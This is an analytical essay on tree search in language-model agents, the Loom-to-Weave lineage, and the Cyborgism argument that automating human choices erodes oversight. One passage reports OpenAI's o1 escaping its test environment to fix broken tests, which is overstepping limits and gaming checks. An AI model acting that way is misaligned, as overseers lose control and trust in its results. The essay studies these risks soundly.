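Zou, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *FML-bench*, compared both systems with four other research agents on 18 machine learning tasks. Most such comparisons don't separate the effect of the search method from that of the tools around it, so Zou and colleagues gave every agent the same model (GPT-5.4), code editor and system for running experiments. Each agent had 100 experiments to improve on an existing method and attempted every task three times.

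AI Scientist-v2 came first with an average improvement of 0.193, where 1 is the full distance between the worst and best possible scores. Autoresearch, which makes one change after another and keeps only those that improve the score, averaged 0.192. AIDE finished in the middle, although one of its creators is an author of the study. AIRA, which uses MCTS with the UCT rule, came last.

Despite the near tie, Autoresearch did well on tasks where small changes often helped, while agents that kept several branches open tended to do better where most changes failed. This makes sense, since a program that keeps only improvements can get stuck if the next improvement requires two changes that don't help separately. Zou and colleagues then built an agent that starts like Autoresearch and branches when progress stops. It beat the other six, but they designed it after studying results from the same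 benchmark, so it still needs to be tested on new tasks.

Neither the number of distinct solutions an agent tried nor the number of tokens it used was significantly associated with its final result, so a larger or more varied search is not necessarily better.

### One long session instead of a tree

When AIDE was built, a language model usually returned code and an outer program ran it. Current models can edit files, run code and read the error messages themselves. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) examines whether such models still need an outer program to organize the search. It uses tasks from past Kaggle competitions to build the most accurate models, and counts how often an agent's entry would have earned a medal.

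Direct access to files and a command line made by far the largest difference. With this access, Brilliantov and colleagues compared four ways of organizing repeated attempts over 24 hours, using the open-weight model GLM 5.2. The program continued from the latest attempt, continued from the best one, used a rule similar to UCT to balance good scores against little-explored attempts, or started afresh each time. They found no statistically significant difference between any two methods, and the largest average gap was 2.7 percentile points on the human leaderboards (95% confidence interval −1.4 to 6.6).

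This is weaker evidence against tree search than it sounds. Each attempt could last up to six hours, so a 24-hour search may have had as few as four nodes, which leaves little room for one rule to do better than another.

Brilliantov and colleagues also removed the outer search and let one agent, which they call Malena, work in a single session for the whole 24 hours, with a brief prompt to continue whenever it stopped. Malena won significantly more medals than any of the four search methods. They then compared it with four published systems that use trees or teams of agents. With GLM 5.2, Malena earned a medal in 62.5% of competitions, and the best of these systems did so in 47.1%.

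The model cost about $12 per run, compared with about $2 for one rival system, because the agent's whole history went back to the model at every turn. This difference had less effect on the total cost because 24 hours of computing hardware cost between $24 and $85.

More agents didn't help either. The table shows results on a smaller set of 14 tasks. The last column assumes somebody could pick each run's best submission by its hidden test score.

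| Setup | Medals, agent's choice | Medals, best submission |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 55.7% | 60.4% |
| One agent that delegates to helpers | 45.2% | 47.0% |
| Three independent agents | 52.4% | 60.7% |
| Three agents that exchange messages | 33.3% | 53.0% |

The three agents shared one machine, which may have slowed them down, and the uncertainty is large because there were so few tasks. Still, the three agents that exchanged messages produced a medal-winning solution in 53% of cases but submitted it in only 33%. They had to choose by their own validation results, so they faced the familiar problem of best-of-n selection with an imperfect score.

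In the long session, the model searched extensively and organized the search itself. Brilliantov and colleagues found that the agent built one working program and then tested many changes to it, reusing earlier code and saved models. It tried relatively rare techniques and, toward the end, concentrated more on raising the score. An outer program that chooses which attempt to extend therefore adds little to what a strong model already does.

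This depends on the model. With Gemma 4 31B, a smaller model, a tree-search system averaged higher than the single session, though the difference was within the margin of error. Brilliantov and colleagues also warn that they may have tuned their own agent more carefully than the rival systems. Because a Kaggle competition has a clear numerical goal, these results are little evidence about research in which choosing the goal is part of the work.

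### How much of today's autonomy comes from search?

In November 2026, the evaluation organization METR updated its estimates of the length of tasks that AI models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. This length doubled every four months in the original estimates, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). For the update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added tasks that would take people far longer and found that some abilities are still improving exponentially (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026).

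The trend in METR's data is more certain than the exact task lengths. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation. But a systematic error in the human times, as large as the usual difference between people, would change the task lengths by a factor of 2.3. The true length behind an estimate of 10 hours could then be anywhere from about 4 to 23 hours.

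Performance in everyday work may also be much lower. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's method with data OpenAI and Google published about their internal use. At an 80% success rate, the METR-based estimates of task length are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. This is probably partly because real work is messier than a benchmark.

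None of these figures separates the contribution of search from that of training. Developers' own accounts would be the best evidence, but they can be hard to get. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR access to internal information, then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. So the published assessment can't show how much of Anthropic's progress came from tree search or parallel sampling.

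DeepSeek was more open about R1, which it trained on independent answers after abandoning tree search. Together with the Kaggle experiments, this suggests that explicit tree search accounts for only a small part of what strong general-purpose agents can do in late 2026. Most of their ability probably comes from training, tools that let them see the results of their actions, and runs long enough for them to correct their mistakes. This inference relies on models with published methods, and a company could be using far more search in private.

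Selection among samples is still essential, but much of it now happens during training. Training reinforces behaviors that lead to higher-scoring answers, such as a reasoning model backtracking or an agent abandoning a failed experiment.

Training of this kind works best where a program can check the result, and models are still weaker where it can't. According to Newsroom America, METR had models design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A tree search over research ideas would need this kind of judgment to choose between branches, so generating more ideas would not make up for poor judgment.

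## Did the automated methods draw on human steering tools?

There is little sign that Loom influenced the best-known automated methods, whose developers mostly cite older research on search and game playing. People who steered GPT-3 by hand discovered early that it reasons better in steps, but this was before Loom existed. The clearest link is MiniHF, an open-source project from 2023. JD-P explains on the project's GitHub page, *MiniHF*, that it combines a Loom-like interface with a tree search that can make the user's choices automatically.

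### What the search papers cite

*Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) takes the idea of searching a tree of partial solutions from Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon, who began studying problem solving this way in the 1950s. It contrasts its language-model judge with the hand-written rules of the chess computer Deep Blue and the learned scores of AlphaGo. Its 44 references include A*, a 1968 method for finding shortest paths, and a survey of MCTS, but none is about Loom.

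RAP draws on similar sources. *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model* (2023), the paper that introduced it, cites the original work on MCTS, AlphaZero and its successor MuZero, and a 1948 paper on the mental maps of rats and people. It cites neither Janus nor Reynolds and McDonell. *Language Models, Agent Models, and World Models* (2023) also describes RAP's search as the classic form of MCTS. LATS came out a few months after RAP and tree of thoughts, so its developers could build on both.

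Best-of-n also has older roots. Speech recognition programs used beam search in the 1970s, and later speech and translation systems often produced a list of candidate sentences and re-ranked it with a second model. Stiennon and colleagues published their best-of-n results in 2020. Janus first used GPT-3 that summer and built Loom some months later, almost certainly too late to have inspired their work.

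The lack of a citation to Loom is, by itself, only weak evidence that it had no influence. Researchers usually cite papers, while Loom spread through GitHub, forum posts and conversation, and someone can pick up an idea without knowing where it came from. Someone on these teams may have seen Loom, but the work they cite is enough to explain their methods. Branching, scoring partial solutions and backtracking were all in AI textbooks long before GPT-3.

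### Step-by-step prompting

There is a better case for influence on chain of thought, which tree of thoughts extends. In *Cyborgism*, Janus says that several people who used GPT-3 heavily knew about the technique in 2020. Gwern's page *NN Inner Monologue* supports this. It dates the discovery to July 2020, when users of AI Dungeon and OpenAI's API noticed that GPT-3 failed at simple multiplication but could often do it when they had a character in a fictional dialogue work through the problem one step at a time.

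Some of the evidence for this claim was written at the time rather than recalled later. Zachary Robertson described such a dialogue in a 2020 post, *You Can Probably Amplify GPT3 Directly*. *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* (Reynolds and McDonell, 2021) cites this post and two 2020 experiments by the Twitter user KaryoKleptid. In one of the experiments, GPT-3 tried possible answers one after another and checked each, which is a simple search written out as text. The paper that made "chain of thought" the standard name appeared in 2022.

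Gwern's explanation of why steps help also shows how close the technique is to stepwise selection. If a problem takes five steps and the model gets each one right 90% of the time, it solves the whole problem 59% of the time (0.9⁵). At 99% per step, it succeeds 95% of the time. If errors are independent and a selector can recognize a correct step, it could also raise accuracy from 90% to 99% per step by drawing two candidates for each step and keeping a correct one, since both would be wrong only 1% of the time.

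In the early demonstrations, a person guided GPT-3 through the steps. This was impractical for thousands of benchmark questions, so Reynolds and McDonell replaced the guidance with a fixed sentence, "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps." They also automated the decision about when to move to the answer. After each token, a program calculated how likely the model was to continue with "Thus, the correct answer is". When this probability peaked, the program inserted the phrase and made the model answer.

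They also suggested using language models to grade open-ended answers, because GPT-3 was much better at noticing errors in a passage than at writing one without errors. So by February 2021, two years before tree of thoughts, people who had built a tool for human writers were also automating parts of the human's job. Their method was far from reliable. In one printed example, GPT-3 is asked for f(f(3)) where f(x) = x × x, and it works through the steps but answers 27 instead of 81.

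In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) later cited this work and tested its sentence against others on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems. The table shows some of their results with a tuned version of GPT-3.

| Text placed at the start of the answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No reasoning prompt | 17.7% |
| "Abrakadabra!" | 15.5% |
| "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps." | 72.2% |
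| "First," | 77.3% |
| "Let's think step by step." | 78.7% |

Reynolds and McDonell's 2021 sentence worked almost as well as the famous one Kojima and colleagues published in 2022. Kojima and colleagues cite the earlier work, but they also built on the 2022 chain-of-thought paper and took "First," from research on robots, so the citation doesn't show where they got the idea. They point out that Reynolds and McDonell treated their sentence as an example for one task and didn't measure its effect across many. Kojima and colleagues added to that work by showing that a single sentence worked on very different problems.

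Step-by-step prompts quickly became part of automated selection. On the GSM8K word problems, Google's PaLM model scored 43.0% with the prompt from Kojima and colleagues, and 70.1% when a program also took a majority vote over several answers. The RAP paper cites the work of Kojima and colleagues, so an indirect chain of citations connects AI Dungeon users to a tree search program. The chain documents the history of step-by-step prompting, which the users discovered by writing dialogues, and none of it concerns choosing among branches.

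It's also unclear how much difference the early users made. Gwern lists later rediscoveries of the technique by EleutherAI, an open research group, and by several academic teams, one of which called it a "scratchpad". Researchers would therefore probably have found it without AI Dungeon, though perhaps somewhat later.

### MiniHF and Weave

MiniHF's connection to Loom is explicit. John David Pressman, who publishes on GitHub as JD-P, built MiniHF with collaborators to help people write with models running on their own hardware. These models were weak in 2023, but a weak model sometimes writes a good passage by chance. Pressman credits Loom with making use of such passages, and MiniHF's web interface works the same way.

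JD-P also thought that Loom demanded too much of its users, because sorting through branches is tiring and people find it unnatural to manage a large tree. JD-P concluded that "Loom-like tools want to be tree searches", because people who get tired of choosing will want to train a reward model on their own judgment and let it choose for them. JD-P also argued that once a program can choose well enough to guide a search, developers can use its scores to train the model that writes the text.

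This is plausible for people who use Loom to get good text out of a weak model, because choosing branches is only extra work for them. It is less convincing for someone like Janus, who uses the choices to decide what the text should be about. As models improve, the first kind of user may also stop needing a tree or a reward model, because the first draft will be good enough.

Weave, MiniHF's tree search, uses two small add-ons to one underlying model. The generator writes continuations and the evaluator scores them. For each score, the program gives the evaluator a yes-or-no question about the text and measures how strongly it favors "yes". The sample question is whether the text is becoming, or has become, a wedding party. Weave then extends the promising branches and, as in other forms of MCTS, averages scores back up the tree. JD-P says this helps with texts too long for the evaluator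 to read in full.

Weave is closer to Loom than tree of thoughts is, because the wedding question selects for the direction of the story. In the creative writing test by Yao and colleagues, the model voted only on quality. A Weave user still has to choose the direction in advance and put it into words.

MiniHF also let users train the generator against the evaluator's scores, with written principles to guide the scoring. This didn't work reliably because the model eventually produced only "yes" if training ran too long, a clear case of overoptimization. JD-P blamed the yes-or-no setup and hoped to fix it in a later version.

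### Several similar methods in one spring

Weave closely resembles tree of thoughts, but JD-P writes that MiniHF's developers had not read the tree of thoughts paper before designing Weave, nor a similar one by Yuxi Xie and others on decoding guided by self-evaluation. We have only their word for this, but it is credible because the same page openly credits Loom and acknowledges that Weave's design is close to tree of thoughts.

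The dates are also consistent with independent invention. Yao and colleagues ran their experiments between May 5 and May 16, 2023. They describe the RAP paper, which appeared that month, as concurrent work, and the paper by Xie and others as very recent. Counting Weave, at least four groups had combined a language model's evaluations with some form of tree search by about the middle of 2023.

The likely reason is that all the parts had become available. Chain of thought had divided reasoning into steps that a program could branch on, and the search algorithms were decades old. Instruction-tuned models could now give usable evaluations from a prompt, without special training. JD-P noticed the same convergence in research on training models with AI feedback, and thought it made more sense to use what a model had already learned about human values than to build a scorer from scratch.

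Only one of the four groups is known to have started from Loom. Groups with no known connection to Loom reached much the same design, so the similarity between Loom and tree of thoughts is poor evidence that one led to the other.

### What became of Weave

By December 2024, Weave was part of an autonomous agent. JD-P (2024) published code for weave-agent, which works on a task by writing and running Python programs. The agent's history is one long Python file. In each cycle, the agent writes blocks of code and comments to review the situation, act, state the expected result and check whether it occurred. It can also hand part of a task to a subagent with its own time limit.

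The tree search helps write these blocks. The program generates candidates, scores them against a list of questions for that type of block, and keeps the best. No person chooses among the candidates. By default, each search has a budget of 72 and can expand up to 16 candidates at a time, which is far more text than a person would want to read at each branch point.

This is a documented path from a branching interface for writers to an autonomous agent by the same developer. But much of what makes weave-agent autonomous came from elsewhere. JD-P compares its basic pattern to ReAct, a 2022 method in which a model alternates between reasoning and acting, and credits Voyager and Cradle for the idea of using whole programs as actions. Six of the seven people who wrote the tree of thoughts paper also wrote the ReAct paper, so here academic research influenced a descendant of Loom. Janus is also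 credited in the code, but for the idea of an interface that is a natural part of the document the model is writing.

### Recorded choices as training data

A tool like Loom could also contribute to automation through the choices it records. In an ordinary preference dataset, labelers compare two finished answers to the same prompt. A Loom user who picks one of five continuations has implicitly compared it with the other four. The Bradley-Terry formula extends to this case:

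P(user picks A) = e^(r_A) / (sum of e^r over all five continuations)

If A scores 1 and the others score 0, the predicted chance that the user picks A is about 40%.

Each five-way choice gives four comparisons, so matching the 64,800 comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues used would take 16,200 choices, or 540 hours of reading at two minutes per choice. A smaller reward model might need far fewer comparisons. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, a useful scorer needed at least about 2,000, which one person could supply in about 17 hours. These figures are optimistic because the four comparisons from each choice overlap and together carry only about 2.3 bits of information.

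A bigger problem is that users' choices don't reliably show which continuation is better. In the lighthouse example, one writer chose a continuation with clumsy sentences because they wanted a family quarrel, and a reward model trained on that choice would learn to favor clumsy sentences. Users may also pick the first acceptable continuation without reading the rest, or return to a rejected branch the next day. Paid comparisons are less natural, but the labeler has at least read both answers and knows what to judge.

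MiniHF is the closest documented case of such training. Its first usable versions trained a small scorer on users' ratings, but people had to rate many outputs before the scorer could steer the text. The developers then switched to prompting a general model with a yes-or-no question, which worked from the start. When JD-P wrote the project page, MiniHF could not yet tune this evaluator on users' data, though JD-P expected to add this soon. Users could already train the generator on conversations they had exported, so the text they selected could still shape what it wrote.

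Janus, who built Loom, had not tried this by early 2023 either, and in *Cyborgism* listed training models on interaction data and human feedback among the valuable work still to be done. Work on MiniHF suggests one reason such data may matter less than people expected. Once a general model can judge text from a written instruction, developers have less need for thousands of recorded choices, unless they want to capture one person's taste.

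Researchers have since found that a tree can be a good structure for preference data, but their trees didn't come from people. In *Reward Generalization in RLHF*, Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had a program generate answers that share openings and then diverge. GPT-4 compared pairs of these answers in place of human labelers. For each of three tasks, the researchers trained one reward model on about 20,000 of these comparisons and another on about as many comparisons between independently written answers. They then used each reward model to train a language model.

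The language model trained with the tree-based scores won 65% of the comparisons on average. It won 74% on conversation, 63% on school mathematics and 58% on summaries of dialogues. The shared openings reduced the amount of text to compare by about a fifth on average, though not for the summaries. However, GPT-4 both labeled the training data and judged the results, so GPT-4's preferences could explain part of the advantage.

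Qiu and colleagues also found that reward models trained partly on comparisons between unfinished answers did worse than one trained only on complete answers. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to train on Loom trees, because nearly every choice in Loom is between unfinished texts. Such choices might still be useful for training a value estimate, which is meant for partial text, but the researchers didn't test that.

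Chat products could supply much more data than specialist writing tools. Qiu and colleagues note that OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek now let users branch a conversation by editing an earlier message, and they suggest collecting comparisons between branches as preference data in future. When a user edits a question, though, the two answers respond to different prompts, so staying on the new branch may only mean that the second question was clearer. If the user instead asks for another answer to the same message and continues from one of the two, the choice is much closer to an ordinary preference comparison.

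## The argument that human-steered tools lead to autonomous systems

In their 2023 essay *Cyborgism*, Nicholas Kees and Janus hoped that tools like Loom would make language models more useful to safety researchers without making the models more autonomous. They also warned that work on such tools could speed the development of autonomous AI.

### The hope and the warning

Kees and Janus argue that base models lack several things an autonomous agent needs. The models drift instead of pursuing a goal, lose coherence in long texts, know little about their present situation and behave erratically. Most developers treat these as flaws to fix. Kees and Janus would leave the models as they are and have a person supply what is missing. They call this combination a "cyborg" and describe the human as "the only one steering".

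Kees and Janus discuss three ways the plan could fail. The tools might not help much with alignment research. They might help people who make AI more capable as much as people who make it safer, which worries Kees and Janus most. The work could also lead directly to autonomous systems, because it is hard to make an AI much more useful without giving it some of an agent's abilities.

Kees and Janus use the example of a missile. Its designer can improve the shape and the aim, but wind and vibration still limit its accuracy. A computer that corrects the course in flight removes much of that limit, but also moves some of the goal-directed work from the designer to the missile. Kees and Janus expect that once people are steering a model well, they will similarly be tempted to collect data on how they do it "and automate it", which would save effort and allow far more work.

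Their own longer-term plans include something similar. They suggest using data from people's work with a model to tune it to be more "in sync" with its user, and they concede in a footnote that careless tuning of this kind could turn into ordinary capabilities research.

### Six premises

Kees and Janus give a warning, not a full argument. To get from Loom to autonomous systems, the argument needs six premises:

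1. A steering tool is more useful the more selection it applies.
2. Human attention limits how much selection a person can apply.
3. Developers can record or describe people's choices well enough to build a substitute.
4. The substitute is good enough that users prefer it.
5. A system with an automatic selector is more goal-directed.
6. Work on steering tools makes this happen sooner than it otherwise would.

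Premises 1 to 4 support only the prediction that programs will take over much of the choosing. Premise 5 connects this shift to autonomy, and premise 6 makes it a reason for caution about building the tools.

### More selection and limited attention

The case for premise 1 comes from Janus's own experience. Janus could control any feature of a text by choosing branches, but only a few features in each round of choices, so more rounds gave more control.

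But extra selection often brings little benefit. Most of the gain from best-of-n comes from the first few samples, and a very large n does harm when the score is flawed. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern mentions a similar result from queueing theory. Joining the shorter of two randomly chosen queues greatly reduces the longest expected delay, while comparing three or more adds much less. A tool can avoid this limit by offering more branch points instead of more options at each one. Premise 1 is therefore fairly safe as long as the selector can judge unfinished text.

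Premise 2 rests on Amdahl's law, which says that the slowest part of a process limits how much the rest can speed it up. If automation reduces the time for a share p of the work to zero, the whole job becomes at most

1 / (1 − p)

times as fast. Automating half the work at most doubles the speed, and automating 90% makes it at most ten times as fast. Gwern applies this to high-frequency trading. If a human overseer accounts for half of the delay in each decision, no improvement to the algorithm can more than double its speed.

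The limit is tighter for someone choosing branches. In the earlier example, a person needed two minutes to read five continuations. If the model writes them in five seconds, reading takes up 96% of the cycle. An infinitely fast model would save only 4% of the time. Replacing the person with an automatic judge that takes five seconds would make the cycle 12.5 times as fast.

One critical commenter on *Cyborgism* cited Amdahl's law and said they would be very surprised if the approach sped up research by even 50%. A speedup of that size requires handing over only a third of the work, so the forecast was very pessimistic. Another commenter agreed that fully autonomous AI would eventually win, but thought better tools could keep human steering competitive for longer.

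Premise 2 applies best to people who want the finished text and regard choosing between branches as work. Janus, however, used GPT-3 mainly to explore the limits of Janus's own thinking, and having a program read the branches instead would defeat that purpose.

### Can a program learn to make the same choices?

On tasks with checkable outputs, a program can select among candidates without imitating human choices. For example, it can use unit tests to choose among candidate programs without a record of which ones a programmer liked. This makes a substitute for the human selector easy to build, but it also means that the substitute doesn't depend on steering tools, because the tests would work equally well if Loom had never existed.

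A record of choices on open-ended tasks is hard to interpret because a person may pick a clumsy paragraph for where it leads. A written description of what the writer wants now looks like a better starting point, as it did to MiniHF's developers. A model that also has the writer's notes and earlier drafts could infer some of what the description leaves out.

Some choices depend on wishes that the person didn't have beforehand. When GPT-3 produced the manual for the "Loom of Time", Janus had been looking for some revelation about an interface for branching text, but had not chosen or expected a manual. A description of what Janus wanted, written in advance, would not have included one.

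A substitute might not need to make that particular choice, because it could find something else that Janus would have liked as much. For premise 3, this means that developers need some way to predict which results a person will accept, but don't have to reproduce the person's decisions exactly. Such predictions are much harder to make for exploratory writing than for a product description with a clear brief.

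### When people prefer the substitute

Chess is the best precedent for premise 4. In "advanced chess", a person and a chess program play as a team. According to Gwern, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By the early 2000s, the program did most of the playing, but people still contributed a lot by choosing among its suggested moves, much as a Loom user chooses among continuations. From around 2007, human mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square, decided more and more games, and people now mostly prepare openings.

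*Cyborg Periods*, a February 2023 essay, generalizes this into three stages. People first outperform AI, then teams of people and AI outperform either alone, and finally people add nothing or make the result worse. Different fields go through these stages at different times, and some may never reach the last one.

One commenter doubted that chess had reached the point where a human makes the team worse than the program alone, since the person can always play the program's move. But this requires the person to know when to interfere. Suppose a program makes one mistake in 1,000 moves, and a person catches that mistake every time but also replaces 1% of the good moves with bad ones. The person removes one mistake and adds about ten. To improve on the program, they would have to spoil fewer than one good move in 1,000. Someone replying in the same thread guessed that a chess team would gain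 more by spending its money on computing power than on the human.

The commenters disagreed about chess partly because they were comparing ratings from different kinds of tournament. Their disagreement matters less to the argument than it seems to, because users may prefer a substitute that is slightly worse but much cheaper. At the prices assumed earlier, $1,000 buys 1,000 choices by a person or about 83,000 by a model.

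In programming, where tests can check much of the work, people are already stepping back from individual choices. *Humans and Agents in Software Engineering Loops*, an article on Martin Fowler's website, advises people to build and manage the process instead of inspecting everything an agent produces. *Own the Outer Loop*, on Addy Osmani's website, recommends that an independent check decide when the work is done. These articles give advice, so they are weaker evidence than a survey of what programmers do, but they fit premise 4 well.

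The argument is much weaker for open-ended work, where even a good model judge may provide only a small part of the information in an expert's choice. Stories also lack the fixed criterion for winning that chess has, because they have to satisfy someone. One comment on *Cyborg Periods* notes that people's preferences would remain valuable even after AI surpassed them at the work. Users will probably let a program discard bad drafts long before they let it decide what they want to say.

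### Is best-of-n an agent?

Premise 5 depends on what counts as goal-directed. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar et al., 2022) defines agents roughly as systems that would adapt their behavior if their actions affected the world differently.

Suppose a shop uses best-of-n to write product descriptions, with a fixed score that favors enthusiastic ones because they used to sell well. If customers start to distrust enthusiasm, the program will still choose enthusiastic descriptions. It doesn't adapt, so by this test it is not an agent pursuing sales. If the shop regularly retrains the score on new sales figures, the larger system of program and training does adapt.

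A fixed rule can still respond to the world if it measures results. Another program might write ten versions of some code, run them and keep the fastest. On a new computer, a different version may be the fastest, and the program will then choose that one, so it passes the test, at least in a very narrow setting.

*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) builds on this definition and sets three conditions for agency. A system must produce actions, represent how they lead to outcomes, and adapt. A thermostat produces actions but has no such representation, since its designer built the relevant physics into it. Best-of-n with a fixed text score is similar. Monte Carlo tree search comes closer to meeting the conditions, because it estimates where an unfinished text will lead and revises the estimate as results come in.

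*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which proposes building advanced AI without agency, sets a lower standard for having a goal. It treats agency as a matter of degree and divides it into intelligence, the ability to affect the world, and goal-directedness. A system is goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another when all else is equal. By this definition, even best-of-n adds a little goal-directedness, since it favors high-scoring text. But it can affect the world only through the text it returns, and it keeps no goal from one request to the next.

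These limits are easy to remove. The paper warns that a user could turn a system that only answers questions into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do to reach a goal and having a program carry out each answer. If the program also adds the results to the next question, the system can keep track of its situation.

*Selection vs Control* distinguishes two kinds of optimization, which helps show where the change occurs. A selection process creates options, compares them and keeps one, and only the final result matters. A control process, such as the essay's main example of a heat-seeking missile, gets a single path through the world, and each action changes what it can do next. A chess program does both, because it compares thousands of possible moves internally but can play only one.

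Best-of-n over stories is selection, whether a Loom user or a reward model makes the choice. The same search becomes part of a control process when a program uses it to choose purchases or edits to a live website. Premise 5 is therefore weak for programs that only choose text and much stronger for programs that act, observe the results and choose again.

Premise 5 also needs rewording, because the person was goal-directed too. Kees and Janus acknowledge in a footnote that the human and the AI together function as an agent. Replacing Janus with a crude score could even make the system less goal-directed, since Janus pursued an idea across 300 pages and a score can't do that. The defensible version is that more of the goal-directed work happens without a person.

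Training can have a larger effect than selection. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AIs tend to become more driven as developers train them to be more effective, whether or not they want this. One of its examples is OpenAI's o1, which escaped its test environment to fix broken tests. This argument supports concern about distillation more than about best-of-n, which leaves the model unchanged.

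### Replacing the person one branch at a time

The document in the earlier example has 20 branch points with five options at each. At first, a person makes every choice. A program then takes over one branch point at a time until it makes all 20 choices. Suppose that 90% of the time, it makes the choice the person would have made.

| Choices made by the program | Bits supplied by the person | Chance that every choice is the one the person would have made |
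|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46 | 100% |
| 1 | 44 | 90% |
| 5 | 35 | 59% |
| 10 | 23 | 35% |
| 20 | 0 | 12% |

Control shifts gradually across the rows. Someone who lets the program choose at one branch point has little reason to refuse at the next, so a series of small conveniences could remove the person entirely.

The number of choices a person makes is a poor measure of their control over a document. If a document is built through 20 choices, the first can decide between a ghost story and a family quarrel, while the last may only decide between two closing sentences. Someone who makes none of these choices can still prevent publication by reading the finished document and rejecting it, even though that decision supplies at most one bit of information.

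Suppose a program takes over choosing the branches and always picks the one the person would have picked. The document stays the same. But if the person had still been choosing, and bad news halfway through had made them want a gentler ending, they could have chosen one at the remaining branch points. The program would have carried on as before unless somebody changed its instructions. So control depends partly on what would have happened if the person had changed their mind.

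The person can also keep control by writing the program's instructions, revising them after reading the results and deciding when to stop. The article on Fowler's website makes a similar distinction between the "how loop", in which people or agents build the software, and the "why loop", in which people decide what they want from it. A person who hands over all 20 choices gives up the how loop but still controls the why loop. Letting the program rewrite its own criterion and publish the results without approval would be a much larger step, and automating the branch choices doesn't require it.

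Automation does make that step more tempting. If the program writes 100 documents a day and each takes ten minutes to read, checking them all would take almost 17 hours. The person will check a sample, and later perhaps only the documents that the program flags. Similarly, Gwern describes how the US drone program grew so fast that the Air Force struggled to find enough pilots, and how the remaining human control showed signs of becoming a formality. The thought experiment therefore shows why people might not notice how much control they have given up, though it doesn't show that automatic selection inevitably leads to autonomy.

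### Was the person ever steering alone?

The argument so far assumes that the person supplied all the direction at the start. Several commenters on *Cyborgism* questioned this. David Krueger's main objection was that nobody knows how to tell whether a person is still in control of the cyborg they are part of. Control might lie with the person, the machine, or somewhere in between, and Krueger thought only the first was likely to be safe enough.

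A reply suggested that the danger would look less like a struggle between the human and the AI and more like a new set of goals that neither had before. It also argued that cyborgs are in some ways easier to keep safe than autonomous AI. Under Amdahl's law, the slow human limits how much a cyborg can gain from AI, but also how fast a misguided cyborg can do damage.

Another commenter thought that "the human is doing the steering" captures something important but is not always true, because steering also happens within the text the model writes. A count of bits supports this. A 100-word continuation is roughly 130 tokens. Choosing each token freely from a vocabulary of 100,000 would take about 2,160 bits, while picking one of five continuations supplies 2.3 bits. The model determines nearly all the rest, although most of that is ordinary spelling, grammar and sense.

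Kees and Janus could answer that a base model influences the text without steering it, because it predicts the next token and doesn't make its predictions worse to bring about a particular result. But a base model has learned from text written by people with goals, so it can write characters who pursue goals. If the user keeps a character's plan because it reads well, some of the direction has come from the model.

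The answer is even weaker for tuned models. Kees and Janus themselves describe these models as more goal-directed, and because the models produce similar outputs, a person has less to choose between.

This weakens the hope behind *Cyborgism*, because keeping a person at every branch point doesn't guarantee that all the direction comes from them. It also weakens premise 5 a little. If the model was already supplying some of the direction, replacing the person changes the system less than it would if the person had been in full control.

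### Would autonomous systems arrive later without the tools?

Premise 6 is about timing. Human-steered tools can lead directly to autonomous systems, as when MiniHF turned a Loom-like interface into a tree search. They can also contribute indirectly, because people who spend hours with a model notice ways to make it work better. Better tools could also help AI researchers in general.

*LLMs as a Planning Overhang* argues that language models used as tools are not very dangerous in themselves, but will speed things up once agents arrive, because agents can use the same planning abilities. It tentatively concludes that it might be better to develop agents sooner and planning tools more slowly, so that less unused ability builds up. This conclusion depends on agents being inevitable, and hastening them would leave less time to make them safe.

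The main objection to premise 6 is independent invention. At least four groups combined language-model judgments with tree search by about the middle of 2023, and only one is known to have started from Loom. Removing one group may not have delayed the invention much. Suppose each group working alone would take 12 months on average, with the same chance of success in every month. The first of four groups then succeeds after about three months on average, and the first of three after about four, so removing one group delays the invention by about a month. The delay would be longer if there were fewer groups or if the removed group had an insight that the others lacked.

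Commercial demand makes a long delay even less likely. Gwern argues that people usually want a result, such as reaching a destination, and accept advice about the route only because nothing better is available. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* also says that AI companies are trying to build agents because users want them. Companies with these incentives don't need writers to show them that automation would save time.

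The steering-tool community is also very small. Three years after the essay, the *Cyborgism* topic page on the forum LessWrong was still marked as a stub. A group this small has probably contributed little software directly to a large industry. Size matters less for ideas. A few heavy users of GPT-3 discovered step-by-step reasoning early, though academic teams later found it too.

Premise 6 is therefore the weakest part of the argument when applied to past work on Loom. It would be stronger if applied to a large company that recorded millions of users' choices and trained its models on them, because that company could produce something other groups couldn't easily reproduce.

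### Should the software be open?

If steering tools do speed up autonomous AI, their developers might want to keep them private. Kees and Janus suggest avoiding public demonstrations and tools that work without setup, and restricting access more strictly if that isn't enough. They also acknowledge that the better a tool works, the harder it will be to contain. In 2023, a reply to a reader who had tried Loom described the public version as old and difficult to use, and said the newer versions were proprietary or otherwise unavailable.

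*(draft) Cyborg software should be open (?)* makes the opposite case. It argues that people underestimate AI when poor interfaces hide what a model can do, and it expresses the resulting delay in public understanding as

discourse lag = model capability × (amplification by the best possible interface − amplification by the current one)

The draft argues that open tools would reduce the lag and make it easier to persuade governments and funders that AI is dangerous. It also argues that the tools help safety work, which involves a lot of reading and writing, more than capabilities work, which mostly involves running code and already has good tools.

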